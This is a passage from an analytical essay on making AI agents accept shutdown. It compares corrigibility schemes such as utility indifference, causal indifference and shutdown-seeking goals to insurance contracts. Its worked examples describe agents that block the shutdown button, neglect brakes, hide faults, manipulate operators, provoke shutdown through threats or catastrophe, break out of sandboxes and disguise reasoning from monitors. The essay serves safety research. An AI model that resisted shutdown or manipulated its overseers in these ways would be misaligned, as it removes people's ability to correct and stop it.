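In the running example, where the chance of a press is 10 per cent, a deductible of 20 lowers the value of upkeep from 99 to 97 and that of neglect from 100 to 98, so the agent still neglects the switch. But it now has a reason to resist shutdown. Cutting the chance of a press from 10 to 1 per cent gains it 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 units, and it will give up any smaller amount of task value to do so.

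Partial compensation also gives the agent reasons to disable the shutdown button and to avoid reporting faults. A fully compensated agent dismantles a working button only if it has a use for the parts. With a deductible of 20 and a 10 per cent chance of a press, the agent would give up almost 2 units just to disable it. If telling the overseers about a fault raises that chance to 50 per cent, the agent loses 8 units on average by reporting it.

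Holtman's simulated car factory shows how sensitive an agent can be to a shortfall. In one set of runs, the agent receives no compensation, but the designer chooses in advance what an electric car will earn after the button press. If an electric car earns 2 units, as much as a petrol car earned before, the agent doesn't lobby. At 1.5 units, the agent lobbies for five steps and delays the press from the end of the sixth step to the end of the ninth. At 2.5 units, the agent spends two steps bringing the press forward.

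A small deductible may do no harm if the agent would lose more by tampering than it would gain. Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote that roughly correct compensation may be enough when manipulation requires the agent to give up a lot. In the running example, the deductible of 20 is harmless if the agent must give up more than 1.8 units to cut the chance of a press to 1 per cent. This gives the designer some room for error, but no reason to add a deductible on purpose.

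### A retained share of shutdown utility

The agent is careless because the penalty in f(a), −v_S(a), shrinks whenever the shutdown gets worse. The designer can therefore pay the whole bonus, v_N(a), and apply only part of the penalty:

f(a) = v_N(a) − (1 − r) × v_S(a).

Here r is the retained share, the fraction of shutdown utility that the agent still has at stake. After a press, the agent receives v_S(a) + f(a) = v_N(a) + r × v_S(a), so

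expected utility of a = v_N(a) + q × r × v_S(a).

At r = 0 this is utility indifference, and the agent ignores how well the shutdown goes. For any larger r, a bad shutdown lowers its payoff. In the running example, upkeep is worth 99 whatever r is, because a clean stop scores 0. Neglect makes half of all stops fail, which lowers v_S to −100, so neglect is worth 100 − 10r. The agent therefore does the upkeep once r exceeds 0.1. At r = 0.2, for example, upkeep is worth 99 and neglect is worth 98.

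The general condition uses the two quantities from Theorem 6, the task value ε that care costs and the improvement δ that it makes to the shutdown. The agent takes care if

r > ε / (q × δ).

An agent that has done its upkeep also has no reason to resist a press of the button. It expects a clean stop, which scores 0, so its share of that score is also 0 and it ends up with 99 whether or not the button is pressed.

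When Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest leaving a small part of the new reward uncancelled, they are proposing the same adjustment for a different purpose. Their corrective reward becomes

C = W(π, R) − (1 − r) × W(π′, R′),

for some small r. They expect this to make the corrective reward more stable while the agent "likely" goes on behaving as before. They don't mention upkeep.

The concert robot's retained share would have to be very small. If the robot gives everybody a wristband instead of going by looks, it loses an extra 1/600 of a point per person in penalties but later earns an extra 0.495 points per person from drinks. If its retained share is above 1/297, or about a third of one per cent, the extra drinks outweigh the penalties and the robot gives everybody a wristband again. A share below that would motivate very little upkeep.

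### A share of the whole loss

Ordinary coinsurance would make the agent bear a share, s, of its entire loss from a press, v_N(a) − v_S(a). Its expected utility would then be

v_N(a) − q × s × v_N(a) + q × s × v_S(a).

This combines a retained share of s with a deductible of s × v_N(a), and has the effects of both. With s at 20 per cent in the running example, upkeep is worth 97.02 and neglect 96, so the agent maintains the switch. But it will also give up almost 1.8 units to cut the chance of a press to 1 per cent, much as it did with the deductible of 20.

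Holtman tests partial compensation by multiplying the full compensation by 0.9. The factory agent is then no longer indifferent between a second assembly line that it can stop and one that it can't, and it builds the one it can stop. But it also spends two steps lobbying to delay the press of the stop button, and it still waits until after the press to send the stop signal.

Holtman explains that a partially compensated agent gives some weight to what happens after the press when it makes earlier decisions. The formula splits this weight into a useful part and a harmful one. The agent builds the stoppable line because it bears a tenth of the damage after a press, and it lobbies because it also loses a tenth of the task value.

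### Blocking the press instead of preparing for it

A retained share avoids this deductible, but it can still encourage resistance as well as care. A neglectful agent can reduce its average loss by making stops safer or by making them rarer, and it will choose whichever takes less effort. The table compares upkeep with two forms of neglect. The last column assumes the agent also cuts the chance of a press from 10 to 1 per cent, and leaves out the effort this takes.

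| Retained share, r | Upkeep | Neglect | Neglect and blocking, before the cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 99 | 99.5 | 99.95 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 98 | 99.8 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 95 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 99 | 90 | 99 |

At a retained share of r = 0.2, the agent prefers neglecting upkeep and blocking the press to doing the upkeep if blocking costs less than 0.8 units. Raising r makes this less attractive, because the agent bears more of the damage in the few cases where a press gets through. But if the agent can rule out a press altogether, it bears no damage, and it prefers blocking to upkeep whenever blocking costs less than 1 unit, regardless of r.

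The retained share, r, also makes the score for a clean stop matter. Suppose that even the best possible stop scores −5, perhaps because the agent has to abandon a half-finished building. A careful agent then loses 5r units in every press, so cutting the chance of a press to 1 per cent is worth 0.45r units to it (0.09 at r = 0.2 and 0.45 at r = 1). The larger the share, the more the agent gains by avoiding presses. If a clean stop scores +5 instead, the agent gains by provoking presses.

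Under full compensation, the designer can add any constant to the shutdown utility without changing what the agent does before a press. With a retained share, the same constant gives the agent a reason to prevent or cause a press. This is the problem in Theorems 1 and 2, reduced in proportion to r.

A retained share also does not stop the agent from managing the news. In the coin example, if a clean stop scores 0, building the arm that presses the button on tails is still worth 10 and watching the toss is still worth 5.

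### Rare presses

The threshold for r rises as presses become rarer. If the chance of a press is 0.1 per cent, the threshold in the running example is 1 / (0.001 × 100) = 10. Since r is at most 1, no share is large enough to make the agent choose upkeep. Even an agent that bears the full loss from shutdown prefers neglect, because its expected utility is 99.9 with neglect and 99 with upkeep.

The chance of shutdown in this calculation is the agent's own estimate. An agent that has won its overseers' trust, honestly or by deceiving them, expects them to press the shutdown switch rarely, so it has little reason to prepare for shutdown. If that trust is misplaced, the overseers will need a switch that the agent has neglected.

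The designer can make up for the rarity of button presses by giving a failed stop a lower score. An agent with a retained share r bears part of any increase in this penalty, unlike a fully compensated agent. If the chance of a press is 0.1 per cent, a failed stop has to score below −2,000 when r is 1, and below −10,000 when r is 0.2.

Very large penalties create problems of their own. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at −20,000 and r at 0.2, and the chance of a press then rises to 10 per cent. The agent will give up to 4 units of task value to reduce the chance that a stop fails when the button is pressed by one percentage point. It might spend much of its time rechecking its brakes, which is the waste that Soares and colleagues feared from an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what. And if one stop in a hundred fails despite good upkeep, cutting the chance of a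 press back to 1 per cent is worth about 3.6 units to the agent, so it again has a strong reason to block the button.

Holtman describes similar dangers in a penalty of 10,000 units for any change to the agent's reward function. If the penalty is too high, the agent may divert a lot of resources to protecting itself from hazards as unlikely as a giant meteorite. It also becomes easy to blackmail. Someone who threatens to change the reward function unless the agent hands over two cars will get the cars, even if the threat is barely credible. A threat to sabotage the brakes could work the same way on an agent that bears a large share of the loss from a failed stop.

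### Care for the signal

A retained share gives the agent a reason to care only about what happens after it receives the shutdown signal. It can lead the agent to maintain its stopping routine and to build sub-agents that can be stopped, provided the shutdown utility counts the damage sub-agents would do if they kept running. It gives the agent no reason to keep its overseers informed, repair the button or maintain the signal path, because if the signal never arrives, the button does not count as pressed and the agent bears none of the consequences.

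An agent that neglects the signal can then come to neglect the rest of the switch too. Suppose the brakes and the signal path each take 1 unit to maintain. The chance of a press is 10 per cent if the signal path works and zero if it doesn't, and r is 0.2.

| | Brakes maintained | Brakes neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Signal path maintained | 98 | 97 |
| Signal path neglected | 99 | 100 |

The agent maintains its brakes if somebody else keeps the signal path working, but if it is responsible for both, it neglects both, because brakes are no use to it without a signal. Leaving the agent with a share of the loss therefore works only if the designer has another way to protect the signal.

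*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers one such way, a separate reward that is 1 in any state where the button works and 0 otherwise. This gives the agent a reason to care about the button before anyone presses it. The paper combines its rewards lexicographically: the agent considers them in a fixed order and uses a lower one only to choose between options that are equally good by the higher ones. Task utility comes last. Under a strict ordering, the agent would give up any amount of task value for a slightly more reliable button, which again encourages it to check the button endlessly.

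### Paying the agent extra to shut down

An agent that gained from a press would have its own reason to keep the signal path in order. If the designer adds a bonus, b, to full compensation after every press, then

expected utility of a = v_N(a) + q × b.

A bonus for being shut down is a deductible with its sign reversed, because the agent gains from shutdown instead of losing. With a bonus of 20, a working signal path brings the agent 2 units on average and takes 1 unit to maintain, so the agent maintains it. It still lets the brakes rust, because the bonus is the same after a good stop and a bad one. A bonus of 30 together with a retained share of 0.2 would make it maintain both, but the agent would then give up as much as 24 units of task value to raise the chance of a press from 10 to 90 per cent.

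*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates the two opposite mistakes with an agent on a grid. To reach its target, the agent must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. If the designer penalises refusal, the agent first detours to a button that disables such requests. If the designer rewards acceptance, the agent loops back to trigger requests that nobody would otherwise have made.

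Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, embrace the second incentive and propose an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. Such an AI would normally be useless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that gets zero reward for shutdown and a negative reward in every other state. It calls the agent fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts down instead of working. A large reward for shutting down had the same result in Carey's game.

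Goldstein and Robinson therefore propose putting obstacles between the AI and its goal of being shut down. For example, the designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack cryptographic codes, and offer the AI access in return for completing tasks. An AI that can't hack has to complete the tasks. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, which acts as a tripwire by alerting its owners that it has acquired a dangerous ability.

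Goldstein and Robinson see two further advantages over utility indifference. Designers could train the goal directly, by rewarding an AI whenever it presses a shutdown button, whereas the exact balance that indifference requires would be much harder to train. The goal also limits pointless checking. An AI told to make at least a thousand paperclips may go on making and counting them forever, because it can never be certain it has succeeded, but an AI that has shut down can't check anything. It might still take elaborate precautions beforehand, but they expect a straightforward attempt at shutdown to be more reliable than a plan that people might try to stop.

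Goldstein and Robinson warn that training might teach the AI to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and press it repeatedly. The AI might also build sub-agents that don't seek shutdown. They reply that an AI building a sub-agent faces the same dangers as people building an AI, and so has reason to give the sub-agent the same safe goal. This is convincing for sub-agents that could interfere with the AI's own shutdown. But once the AI has shut down, it has achieved everything it wanted, so it has no reason to prevent a sub-agent from running afterward.

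### Provoking the overseers

Soares and colleagues objected to rewarding shutdown mainly because the agent might deliberately cause harm to get somebody to press the shutdown button. In their preprint, Goldstein and Robinson reply that if the AI manipulates people into shutting it down, the only result is that it shuts down, and people can start again with another one.

Commenters on the draft weren't satisfied. One compares the AI to a person who provokes the police into shooting them. For most of the difficult tasks people want done, causing a catastrophe would be a far easier way to get shut down than doing the work, and the AI would have no clear reason to stop at threats. Another commenter suggests that people should commit to shutting the AI down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. They would lose its work but gain an incentive to build better systems. The first commenter replies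 that most other AIs risk something by making threats. If an AI threatens to blow up a building unless it gets money for a staple factory, people will try to switch it off, which would stop it from making staples. A shutdown-seeking AI would get what it wants from the same response.

In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson give a fuller answer. They divide the objection into two worries, that the manipulation will hurt people and that constant shutdowns will make the AI useless. They attribute both to designers putting the obstacles in the wrong place, and argue that a shutdown goal lets designers make such mistakes safely and try again. Suppose an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures so that its users will turn it off. The designers can change the next version so that working serves its shutdown goal better than misbehaving does. One method is a slow shutdown,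 which first reduces the AI's computing power until it can barely operate and can no longer manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown. They say a critic would have to show that no arrangement of obstacles can work to defeat the proposal, though they accept that this might be true of a superintelligent AI.

This answer works for disturbing pictures but is weak for serious harm, because designers can learn from a failure only if they are still in a position to try again, and a capable AI would choose whichever provocation was most likely to work. If designers promised to give in quickly, the AI would need to do less harm to get its way, but it could also escape its work with a threat that took little effort. A slow shutdown removes some of the reward for misbehaviour, as long as the AI does its damage after the process begins.

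Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to test whether the process is safe, and then giving the deployed systems other goals. This protects users from manipulation but leaves the deployed systems without the tripwire. In a footnote to the draft, they propose separate buttons for a "happy" shutdown, which the AI seeks, and a "sad" one, which it avoids. People could use the sad button to punish manipulation, but the AI would then have a reason to disable that button.

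*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea with two nested sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability lets the AI break out, and a simple shutdown button is just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. To guard against unrestricted internet access, for example, the designers could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down when anybody visits it. An AI that could persuade people to do dangerous things could presumably persuade someone to open the page, which would be a much milder way to get itself shut down than causing a disaster. If the AI can't shut down, its secondary goal is to be helpful.

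Conitzer doesn't expect this to be foolproof. The AI might delay its shutdown while it makes the world safer for its plan, or first release other AIs to make sure that the plan succeeds. It might waste its time on escape attempts, or find a way to shut down only after people have come to depend on it. Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody will ever build a dangerous AI under this scheme, and it needs four assumptions:

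- Every dangerous set of abilities includes a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI at that intermediate level before they build a stronger one.
- The AI does escape, and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The last depends on the developers, who may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on.

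### A bonus for accepting shutdown

Hudson instead gives the agent a much smaller bonus for choosing to accept shutdown requests, which it can freely refuse. The agent receives the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. Apart from the bonus, the agent receives the value that its original goal would give each action if it refused all requests. This value is calculated as if no request could stop the agent, so it also has no reason to take a detour to the disabling button. It therefore goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if a request comes. In an experiment with language models, a version of the method written into the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

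The small bonus gives the agent a reason to obey shutdown requests but not to maintain the shutdown equipment. In the running example, the agent would receive the same bonus with or without working brakes, so it would still gain 1 unit by neglecting them. In Hudson's design, the safety of the shutdown and the overseers' information depend on the agent's original goal, and a separate extension handles new agents. Hudson notes that the agent has no strict reason to avoid blocking requests if doing so has no downside for it, and recommends giving disruption of the equipment at least a slight downside. If the equipment were useful for its task, the agent would still gain by dismantling it.

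## Compensating for the event but not for the damage

Utility indifference compensates an agent for being shut down, which removes its motive to resist the shutdown button. It also compensates the agent for any damage its own neglect adds, which removes its motive to maintain the brakes. A designer would like to compensate the agent for the shutdown but leave it to bear the damage, as one type of insurance policy does.

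### A fixed sum for a measured event

Parametric insurance pays a fixed sum when a measured event occurs, regardless of how much the policyholder loses. For example, a storm policy might pay a workshop owner $10,000 whenever the nearest weather station records wind above 100 miles an hour. Suppose such a storm has a 5 per cent chance of occurring in any year and does $10,000 of damage, or $4,000 if the owner has fitted storm shutters, which cost $150 a year. If the insurer pays for the actual damage, the owner gains nothing by fitting them. Under the storm policy, the owner receives $10,000 either way and keeps the $6,000 that the shutters save. That saving is worth $300 a year on average, which is more than the shutters cost, so the owner fits them.

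The drawback is that the payment may not match the loss. A policyholder may lose the roof in a 95-mile-an-hour wind and receive nothing, or receive $10,000 after a 105-mile-an-hour wind that did no harm. Insurers call this basis risk.

A designer can give an agent the same kind of policy by adding a fixed payment, c, to whatever the agent earns by shutting down:

expected utility of a = (1 − q) × v_N(a) + q × [v_S(a) + c].

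In the running example, the task is worth 100, upkeep reduces that by 1, and the chance of a press is 10 per cent. A clean stop scores 0, and neglect lowers the expected score of a stop to −100. With a fixed payment of 100 for a stop, upkeep is worth 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 100 = 99.1 and neglect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. The agent does the upkeep because the payment no longer grows when a stop goes badly.

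Basis risk appears as soon as the task's value changes. If the task's value rises to 150, a careful agent gets 149 by carrying on and 100 by stopping, so cutting the chance of a press to 1 per cent is worth about 4.4 units to the agent. If the task's value falls to 50, raising the chance of a press to 90 per cent is worth about 41 units. Soares and colleagues found the same incentives when the value of shutdown is too low or too high. Even when the payment suits the task, an agent that can rule out a press for less than 0.9 units will do that and skip the upkeep.

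The workshop owner has to accept basis risk because nobody can change the wind, but the agent can change the chance of a button press, so it can act on any mismatch between the payment and its loss.

### Planning for a press that nobody can influence

Causal indifference makes the agent plan as though the press were like the wind. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, explains it with a hidden three-sided die that controls the shutdown button:

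- With a tiny probability, a hidden mechanism holds the button up, however hard anyone pushes.
- With the same tiny probability, the mechanism pushes the button down, whether or not anyone touches it.
- Otherwise the mechanism does nothing and the button works normally.

The agent can see whether the button has gone down but can't see the die. Its utility function counts only the two rare cases. It earns task utility if the mechanism held the button up and shutdown utility if the mechanism pushed the button down. The agent therefore ranks its actions by

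score of a = (1 − w) × (task utility of a with the button held up) + w × (shutdown utility of a with the button pushed down),

where w is a weight that the designer chooses and the agent can't change.

The agent has no reason to try to influence the button by soothing the programmers, guarding it or building an arm to press it, because none of these actions changes whether the button is pressed in either of the cases that count. When the button is pressed, the agent can't tell whether a person or the mechanism pressed it. Only the case where the mechanism pressed it affects the agent's utility, and shutting down earns utility in that case, so the agent shuts down.

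The die has to stay hidden from the agent. An agent that learned the mechanism had done nothing would get zero utility whatever it did, so it would have no reason to obey the button or do anything else.

The agent doesn't need a real die as long as it can calculate what would happen if something outside the situation set the button. Computer scientists call such an outside change an intervention and write it do(·). According to the Arbital article on utility indifference, Olah and Taylor's original rule used interventions.

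The design also needs no compensation. Adding a constant to the shutdown utility raises every action's score equally, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. If the task's value rises from 100 to 150, the agent still doesn't resist the button press, because it can't shift any weight between the case where the button is pressed and the case where it isn't. Like the storm policy, the design preserves the motive for care, but it has no basis risk.

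In the running example, upkeep scores 99 × (1 − w) and neglect scores 100 × (1 − w) − 100 × w. Upkeep wins once w exceeds 1/101, or just under 0.01. In general, an agent takes care that costs ε in task value and improves the shutdown by δ if

w / (1 − w) > ε / δ.

Under causal indifference, the agent's motive for care doesn't depend on q, the true chance of a press, whereas with a retained share it faded as presses became rarer. An agent whose w is 0.1 maintains its brakes even if it expects a press once in a million years.

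A workshop owner who planned this way would assume a one-in-ten chance of a burglary each year, whatever locks were on the door, so they wouldn't pay for a lock. They would still pay $30 a year for the steel cabinet, which saves $600 in each burglary.

The weight also affects how the agent behaves before anyone can press the button. Taylor expects an agent with equal weights to gather resources and put off important decisions until it knows which goal it will have. If w is close to zero, the design turns back into a variant of utility indifference.

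### The conditions for each guarantee

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt state causal indifference as an algorithm and prove when it works. The human's request, H, is 1 if the agent may continue and 0 if it should shut down. Their Algorithm 2 picks the plan that maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)].

E is the expected value, and R_N is the task reward. R_S is 0 if the agent and all its sub-agents shut down, and −k otherwise. The two cases count equally, so the size of k takes the place of w.

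The target property, shutdown instructability, has three parts. The agent is obedient if it always shuts down fully when someone asks. It ensures vigilance if the human always asks for a shutdown when, given what they know, it would leave them better off. It is cautious if the human can expect to be no worse off than some neutral level when it shuts down. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable, so that even an attentive human would never want to stop it.

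The conditions for utility indifference described earlier, from Proposition 16, ensure only a weak form of this property. Proposition 17 gives conditions under which causal indifference achieves the full property.

| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Every first action that is best for the task, given no shutdown request, leaves the human vigilant | The best-scoring plans leave the human vigilant once k is large enough |
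| Ability to stop | Every such first action leaves the agent able to obey | At least one plan leads to full obedience |
| Possible requests | Either request may occur under any plan | No condition |
| Caution | Shutdown is safe for the human under every plan | Shutdown is safe for the human under the best-scoring plans |
| Result | The agent obeys the requests it actually receives | The agent would obey a shutdown request in any circumstances |

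Utility indifference and causal indifference differ most in their conditions on the ability to stop. Under utility indifference, the agent on the construction site leaves out the feature that halts its machinery, so the condition fails. Causal indifference requires only that the agent could have written software with the feature, because a large k then gives the agent a reason to include it. Carey and Everitt conclude that a causally indifferent agent won't build sub-agents that can't be stopped.

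Like utility indifference, causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep the human vigilant.

### How much care is enough

The proof of Proposition 17 makes k so large that obedience always wins. Let η be the largest expected task reward, ignoring its sign. For every plan that sometimes fails to stop, the proof requires

k > 2η / (chance that the plan fails to stop after a request).

Any such plan then scores below −η, while a fully obedient plan scores at least −η. If η is 100, k must exceed 400 to rule out a plan whose stops fail half the time, and 200,000 to rule out one whose stops fail once in a thousand requests. Ordinary upkeep requires a much smaller k. In the running example, where 1 unit of upkeep prevents half of all stops from failing, any k above 2 is enough.

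A very large k is suitable if some plan makes a stop completely certain. But real brakes can always fail, and an agent with a very large k would recheck them endlessly, giving up much of its task to make failure slightly less likely. Soares and colleagues warned against this behavior.

How much an agent overspends depends on w and on how quickly the benefit of further checks declines. Suppose a stop still fails half the time without upkeep, but no amount of upkeep guarantees success. The table shows how many of its 100 units the agent spends on upkeep in two cases. In the first, each unit halves the remaining risk. In the second, the benefit declines more slowly, with one unit dividing the original risk by two, two units dividing it by three, and so on.

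| Weight on an imposed press, w | Upkeep if each unit halves the risk | Upkeep if the benefit declines slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 13 | 98 |

Even a badly chosen weight wastes little when each check halves the risk. But if the benefit of each further check declines slowly, an agent with a weight of 0.99 spends nearly all its resources on its own safety checks.

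The designer therefore has to choose w, because the theory doesn't determine its value. One option is the true probability of a press. If both utility functions were right, this would lead to the best amount of care, because it would weight each case by its probability. But if presses are rare, the agent would again do almost no upkeep. The designer also has a reason to set w higher, because the button is there in case the task utility is wrong, and a wrong task utility may overstate what the agent loses by taking care.

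A high weight also distorts decisions that don't involve upkeep, because the agent uses the same weight for every decision. Suppose a project would add 20 units to the task but make a shutdown 10 units worse, because the agent would have to dismantle a half-finished building. If the true chance of a press is 10 per cent, the project is worth 17 units on average, but an agent with a w of 0.9 turns it down. The designer might instead set w near the true chance of a press and make failed stops score worse. This would strengthen the motive for upkeep without making the agent avoid every long project.

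### Which parts of the switch the agent looks after

The agent has a reason to maintain whatever lies between the imagined press and a safe stop, including the signal path. With a retained share, the agent let the signal path decay because it lost nothing when a signal never arrived. In Carey and Everitt's version, the agent imagines that the human has made a request, and a request that never gets through counts as a failed stop.

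Suppose again that maintaining the brakes and maintaining the signal path each take 1 unit off the agent's score, and let w be 0.1. A failed stop scores −200, and neglected brakes fail half the time. The agent maintains both, because doing so scores 88.2, compared with 79.1 for maintaining only the signal path, 69.1 for only the brakes and 70 for neither.

The designer has to choose carefully where the imagined event takes place. In Taylor's version, the hidden mechanism moves the button itself. The agent then has a reason to maintain the wire that leads from the button, but not to free a button that has jammed, since the mechanism would push it down anyway. If the agent instead imagines a human asking it to stop, the request takes effect through the button, so the agent has a reason to keep the button working.

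Neither version protects what comes before the request, including the human's knowledge of what the agent is doing. In Carey and Everitt's Example 25, an agent under utility indifference manipulates its operator and then obeys the resulting instruction. A causally indifferent agent does the same.

Manipulation makes an operator who wants a shutdown fail to ask for it half the time. The agent earns 1 by continuing and an extra γ by manipulating. Manipulation raises the half of its score that covers a request to continue from 1 to 1 + γ, and it doesn't change the half that covers a request to shut down. The agent therefore manipulates the operator however small γ is.

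| What the operator wants | What the manipulated operator asks for | Chance | Operator's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Continue | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shut down | Shut down | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shut down | Continue | 1/4 | −3 |

The operator's average utility is ½ − ¾ = −¼, compared with ½ if the agent had left them alone. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, repeats the example. (Both texts print a loss of 4 in the worst case, which doesn't fit the average of −¼ that they give. A loss of 3 does.)

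Raising the penalty for a failed stop wouldn't help, because the agent already obeys every request. Carey and Everitt propose requiring every plan to keep the operator vigilant.

This gap is hard to close with an indifference method. Reporting a fault makes shutdown more likely, and the method removes any reason for the agent to care about that. Thorstad drops the rule that an agent must not cause shutdown requests, and doesn't assume that an agent would be wrong to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. This would allow an honest warning, but Thorstad treats repairing and preserving safety measures as a separate matter.

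### Planning for unlikely worlds

A causally indifferent agent gives all its attention to cases that almost never happen. Taylor identifies two problems with this.

The first is that the agent makes bad bets, as Wentworth's agent did. Suppose the programmers have a 10 per cent chance of trying to press the button. In the case where the mechanism holds the button up, the agent still expects them to try 10 per cent of the time. It would therefore accept a bet in which it gains 5 units if somebody pushes the button and the button stays up, and loses 0.1 units otherwise. The agent values this bet at about 0.4 units in that case. But a button that somebody pushes nearly always goes down, so the agent nearly always loses.

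The second problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out to Taylor, is more dangerous. If the programmers push the button and nothing happens, they may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. Suppose this would destroy all 99 units of the task. In the case where the button stays up, the agent loses 9.9 units on average, and it will give up almost that much to make sure the programmers don't fight back. For example, it might manipulate them psychologically to weaken their will to stop it, even though it doesn't care about the button.

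Programmers could promise not to use bombs if the button failed, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic. Ordinary utility indifference is less exposed to the problem because it is based on the cases in which the button really does stay up, and in most of those nobody has pushed it.

The same blind spot can distort upkeep. People usually press a shutdown button because something has gone wrong, but the agent prepares as if presses came at random. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a fire, and fires account for nine presses in ten, so the chance of a press is also about 1 per cent. The agent can give up 1 unit to fireproof its brakes, which would otherwise fail in a fire, for a score of −200. Fireproofing has a real average benefit of 0.009 × 200 = 1.8 units, so it is worthwhile. But an agent with a w of 0.1 expects a fire in only 1 per cent of its imagined presses. It calculates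 a benefit of 0.1 × 0.01 × 200 = 0.2 units and a loss of 0.9, so it doesn't fireproof the brakes.

Taylor traced the betting and resistance problems to the agent's strange beliefs about how the button relates to what people do. A method without imagined interventions might avoid these problems, but Taylor was unsure whether one existed.

### Two evaluators with a veto

John Wentworth and David Lorell's two-evaluator proposal replaces the fixed weight with a veto. Before the button's final position is settled, the agent takes an action only if it is acceptable to both the task evaluator, which assumes the button will stay up, and the shutdown evaluator, which assumes it will go down. Otherwise the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

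Wentworth and Lorell expect the evaluators to strike a deal. Each is sure it knows whether the button will be pressed, so each offers the other full control of the agent if it turns out to be wrong. Each expects to gain from this trade and give up nothing. Under the deal, the agent pursues the task if nobody presses the button and shuts down if somebody does.

The veto encourages care before that point. In the running example, the shutdown evaluator scores upkeep at 0 and neglect at −100. If the default action scores −10, the shutdown evaluator vetoes neglect, however highly the task evaluator scores it. It would also veto building machines that could not be stopped, if they made a shutdown worse than the default would.

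This removes the need to choose w, but the default action then sets the standard of care. With a default of −10, the shutdown evaluator accepts any plan in which up to 5 per cent of stops fail. With a default of −100, it accepts complete neglect. If the default is the best possible outcome for the shutdown evaluator, that evaluator can veto every other plan, and the agent does nothing useful. Wentworth and Lorell recognise this difficulty, which matters because doing nothing is the obvious safe default. The designers must also decide how the evaluators share the gains from any plan that both prefer to the default.

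A commenter objects that an evaluator could use its veto as a threat, refusing every plan until it gets a larger share. Another expects the evaluators to try to destroy each other before the button's state is settled, since each would do better without the other's veto. The proposal assumes that the designers can prevent this and make the evaluators keep their agreements.

If people can press the button at any of several times, Wentworth and Lorell would add an evaluator for each time the first press might come. A commenter objects with the example of an investment that costs 1 unit now and brings in 10 units at every later step. An evaluator certain of a shutdown at the second step might count only the cost and veto the investment. Wentworth replies that this evaluator has a different utility function, so the task's costs and benefits needn't count in the same way. That answers the example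 as stated, but a shutdown evaluator could still block a useful project if starting it made an early stop worse.

The debate about the signal path is more encouraging. One critic argues that the evaluators are certain about the button but not about the signal that reports it, so they might tamper with the signal or leave it out when the agent copies itself. The reply is that each evaluator is sure the button will be in the position it favours, so each expects to lose if the signal is wrong and has reason to keep it accurate. A causally indifferent agent maintains its signal path for the same reason.

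Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agent in their proposal has no reason to keep the button working or its operators safe. If one of its plans would kill the operators as a side effect, neither evaluator would rate the plan lower for that reason, because each already treats the button's position as given.

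## Monitoring care and making it a condition

Causal indifference gets an agent to maintain its brakes by changing which cases it plans for. An insurer that can see what its customers do has a more direct remedy, which is to make the lock a condition of the policy. Arnott and Stiglitz note that insurance markets can be efficient even when customers influence the events they insure against, as long as their precautions are observable. But Parra and Winter point out that a court may also have to observe a precaution before the insurer can enforce the policy. For example, an insurer may know that a driver is reckless but be unable to prove it.

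### Checking before a theft or after one

Shavell devotes about half of the 1979 paper to insurers that observe care. Such an insurer can use what it sees when it sets the premium or when it receives a claim. The two approaches differ in the workshop example, where a $30 lock lowers the yearly chance of losing $1,000 worth of tools from 10 to 4 per cent.

If the insurer checks for the lock in advance, it can offer full cover for $40 with the lock and $100 without it, so the owner saves $60 on the premium by spending $30 on the lock. If it checks only after a theft, it can sell cover for $40 and refuse to pay if there was no lock. An owner without a lock then bears the theft losses, which average $100 a year, so buying the lock is again worthwhile.

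Checking for a lock only after a theft is cheaper than checking every year. If each visit costs the insurer $50, yearly visits cost more than the lock's net saving of $30 a year, while visits after thefts average only $2 a year. But a fire may destroy the evidence, and if the investigator makes a mistake, a careful owner loses the whole $1,000. Spot checks are a compromise. If the insurer visits one customer in ten and fines those without a lock, the fine has to exceed $300 to make a $30 lock worth buying.

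Some insurers also help with the precautions. Parra and Winter suggest that companies often buy insurance for the insurer's services in managing risk as well as for protection against losses.

### Noisy evidence of care

Insurers usually have to rely on indirect evidence of care, such as a forced door or a record of sudden braking. Holmström's 1979 work on contracts showed that even a noisy signal can improve a contract if it adds information about care that the loss itself doesn't provide. A theft through an unlocked door is stronger evidence of carelessness than a theft through a broken one, so the policy should pay less for it. The colour of the stolen tools is not evidence of care, so making the payment depend on it would only add risk. The same principle explains why a deductible is best when care affects only the probability of a theft, since the amount taken is then no further evidence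 of care.

A car insurer can collect such evidence by offering customers a discount on later premiums if they let it track their driving for a while. Being tracked may make people drive more carefully, but the offer may also attract people who were already careful, so simply comparing them with other customers could exaggerate the effect of tracking.

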